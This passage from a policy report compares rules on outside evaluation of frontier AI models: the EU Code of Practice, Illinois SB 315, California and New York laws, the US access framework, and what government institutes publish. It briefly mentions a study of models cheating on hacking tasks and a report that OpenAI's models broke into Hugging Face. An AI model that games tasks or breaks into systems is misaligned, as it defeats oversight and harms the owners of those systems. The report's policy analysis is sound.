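| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, for the most capable models, with two exceptions | The developer publishes a summary, if managing the risk requires it | Mostly yes after release; before release, confidentiality terms apply |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, a yearly compliance auditor from 2028 | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted audit report | No, the developer may require confidentiality |
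| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | The developer summarises outside evaluators' involvement | No special protection for outside evaluators |
| US framework for early government access | Voluntary on paper | The government has not released the terms | The government has not released the terms |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta, DeepSeek or Z.ai. xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to the Commission's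 *General FAQ*, a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before it goes on the market. Every signatory must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The tests should therefore cover whether people can control the model as well as what it can do.

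An independent evaluator is defined as one that does not depend on the developer financially or operationally and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The definition does not mention publication, so a developer could arguably hire an evaluator that meets it and still keep the right to approve the evaluator's report.

Signatories to the EU Code of Practice can go without outside evaluators in two cases. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, give or take a negligible margin, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker calls this clause "pretty broad ranging" and gives the example of a company that releases three models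 at once and relies on its safety case for the largest when it assesses a smaller one. The reference model can be one that was on the market before July 2025, so it might never have had an outside evaluation itself.

The other case is when a signatory looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It may then proceed, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Evaluators who need commercially confidential information count as qualified only if they agree to protect it. In principle, a developer could offer an unreasonably strict NDA, find that nobody would sign it and report that it found no qualified evaluators.

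The Code calls for "adequate" access, which may include activations, gradients and a helpful-only version of the model. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. It defines "appropriate" measures as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their three access levels. They suggest that the lowest level might be suitable for a minor update, the middle level for a large jump in capability, and the highest level for a model whose release depends on the results.

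#### When evaluators may publish

Evaluators have clearer rights once a model is on the market. Signatories must then give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Signatories must not retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing findings. In return, evaluators must follow the developer's disclosure procedure and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat.

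That procedure must not let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. The limit is stricter than many terms developers have used. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code, yet Anthropic's model safety programme requires the company's consent to publication even after the problem is fixed, and one of OpenAI's contract clauses requires written approval but sets no deadline for giving it. Neither term should apply to evaluators who test a released model under the Code.

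This protection has two weaknesses. A developer may extend the delay in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk, and the Code names nobody to settle disputes over an extension. The protection also appears to cover only evaluators the developer has given access under its own published criteria. A researcher with an ordinary account would still have to worry about OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing.

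The Code sets no such deadline for evaluators who test a model before release. It asks developers to let these evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluators can still take a concern to the regulator. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has opened a confidential whistleblowing channel for people who work with AI providers.

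#### What only the AI Office sees

Signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report, redacting only what national security laws require. The report contains all evaluation results relevant to the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the access that outside evaluators had. They must also attach any available reports from those evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why there were none.

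The public gets much less. Developers must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model. An outsider checking a developer's conclusions would most need the random samples, which go only to the AI Office.

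The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). These powers also apply to developers that have not signed the Code. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

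### Open-source models and platform data in EU law

To count as open-source under the AI Act, a model must have a licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and its developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. This test is less strict than the Open Source AI Definition because it doesn't require the training code or detailed information about the data. DeepSeek R1 could plausibly qualify, but a model whose licence has commercial restrictions, such as Muse Spark Open, probably would not.

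The European Commission (2025) confirms that the documentation measures in the Code's transparency chapter do not apply to a model that passes, unless it poses systemic risk. Its developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The summary is useful to evaluators but far too general to show whether a particular test question was in the data.

Developers of the most capable open-source models are not exempt from the documentation rules and must meet the full set of safety duties, including assessing and reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. One access duty is easier for them, because the Code lets signatories give evaluators a released model through a public download. The Code also requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks are unacceptable. They can no longer do this once people have copied the weights,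 so evaluation before release matters more for these models.

A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives approved researchers a right to internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The researchers must commit to publishing their results free of charge. A company can ask to change a data request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but it has no general right to approve the findings.

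The right applies only to services that the Commission has designated, and a service needs at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to qualify for designation. The right could already cover a chatbot that is part of a designated platform, as Grok is part of X, if the research concerns risks on that platform. A chatbot with its own website or app is covered only once the Commission designates it, even if it already has enough users. Designation could greatly help studies of downstream impact, because researchers could request usage records instead of relying on volunteers' conversations, as they must now.

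### Audits in Illinois, disclosure in California and New York

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The audit requirement covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin in 2028, so no company has yet had to publish one.

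The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, including whether it follows its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not require the auditor to test a model. A developer could pass by following a weak framework, and the audit report might contain no new measurement of what the developer's models can do.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, gives auditors access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit. But the developer may make them read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and bind them to confidentiality. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result.

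The developer, not the auditor, publishes the report, and has 30 days after receiving it to post a summary and a redacted copy. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that developers have discretion to make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Senate's text requires them to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. By contrast, the text of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* did not mark where companies had removed details.

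State officials may not see much more than the public does. Under the Senate's text, they receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer may make the same redactions. If they obtain an unredacted report or the auditor's notes, the state's public records law does not require them to release either. The law also exempts reports of serious incidents, but from 2029 the state must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals of them.

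The penalties are modest for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. A company might prefer a fine to publishing a very damaging report, although the state could sue again.

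California and New York require disclosure but no audits, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. Large developers must publish a framework that covers their use of outside assessors, and report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A developer can meet the reporting requirement by truthfully stating that it involved no outsiders, unless its framework promised to involve them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one template.

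These laws protect some employees better than they protect evaluators. In Illinois, developers' contracts may not stop staff who work on safety risks from disclosing violations, and California also protects whistleblowers. Outside evaluators are not the developer's employees, so the NDAs that METR and others have signed would probably still bind them.

One provision of the Illinois law helps with early testing. Under the Senate's text, a developer that shares a model mainly for research or evaluation has not "deployed" it, so it can give evaluators early access before publishing its transparency report.

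### What government institutes publish

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US centre CAISI both test models with developers' cooperation, but how much they publish about those models varies. In May 2024 the UK institute reported results for five leading models but identified them only by colours. Later that year it and CAISI's predecessor published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. More recently the UK institute named the models in its study of cheating on hacking tasks.

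CAISI's detailed reports on Chinese downloadable models include leading American models mainly for comparison. They give scores on selected tests for versions of the American models without the public safeguards, but readers get no full report on those versions.

Some information about the institutes' work comes only from developers. For example, Anthropic disclosed how little time the UK institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an institute publishes nothing, readers have to rely on the developer to describe the test fairly, including any weaknesses the institute found.

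The institutes have not agreed on what to withhold, but UK AISI notes that being open about methods is probably less of a problem for ordinary public benchmarks than for tests of dangerous capabilities. An institute could therefore publish its coding and mathematics results in full and keep parts of its biology tests secret.

### The US framework and the bills in Congress

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the government imposed the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing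 system in practice.

As of early November 2026, the Trump administration was refusing to release information on the AI testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Without it, outside evaluators cannot compare the government's tests with their own or judge whether the government treats all developers alike. Developers have a strong reason to cooperate with a voluntary scheme if the government can force them to withdraw a product.

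Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they would go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
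- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

These powers would give the government more evidence, but it could test or block a model without anyone having to publish the results. Independent researchers would gain little from government evaluators inside a company if the findings stayed confidential. The proposals' clearest effect on publication is that none would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could still require developers to publish their redacted audit reports.

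### Security and public results

Governments have some reasons for secrecy that private evaluators lack. A government institute may need classified knowledge about weapons to write a realistic test, and even the choice of questions could reveal what its experts consider important. It may also learn of a flaw that affects several companies before any of them has fixed it. Publishing the details in either case could cause irreversible harm.

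Another argument is that companies will be more candid in private. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, which gives a developer reason to show an auditor as little as possible. This concern is serious where access is voluntary, because the developer can decline, but weaker in Illinois, where the law entitles the auditor to see the necessary material.

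One reason to make results public is that governments may make mistakes or have interests of their own. The US government tests both American and Chinese models while wanting American companies to compete with Chinese ones. A published standard would have let others judge whether the government had overreacted to the flaw in Fable 5.

Confidential reporting also does not guarantee that regulators are well informed. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

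*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes terms for private evaluators that would also suit government ones. The developer could redact sensitive information within narrow limits, the evaluator would keep editorial control, and the report would state whether any redaction affected its conclusions. Serious concerns that the developer left unresolved would go to a government body. Security is a poor reason for a government institute to hide the rules under which it tests a model, though it is a good reason to withhold a working attack.
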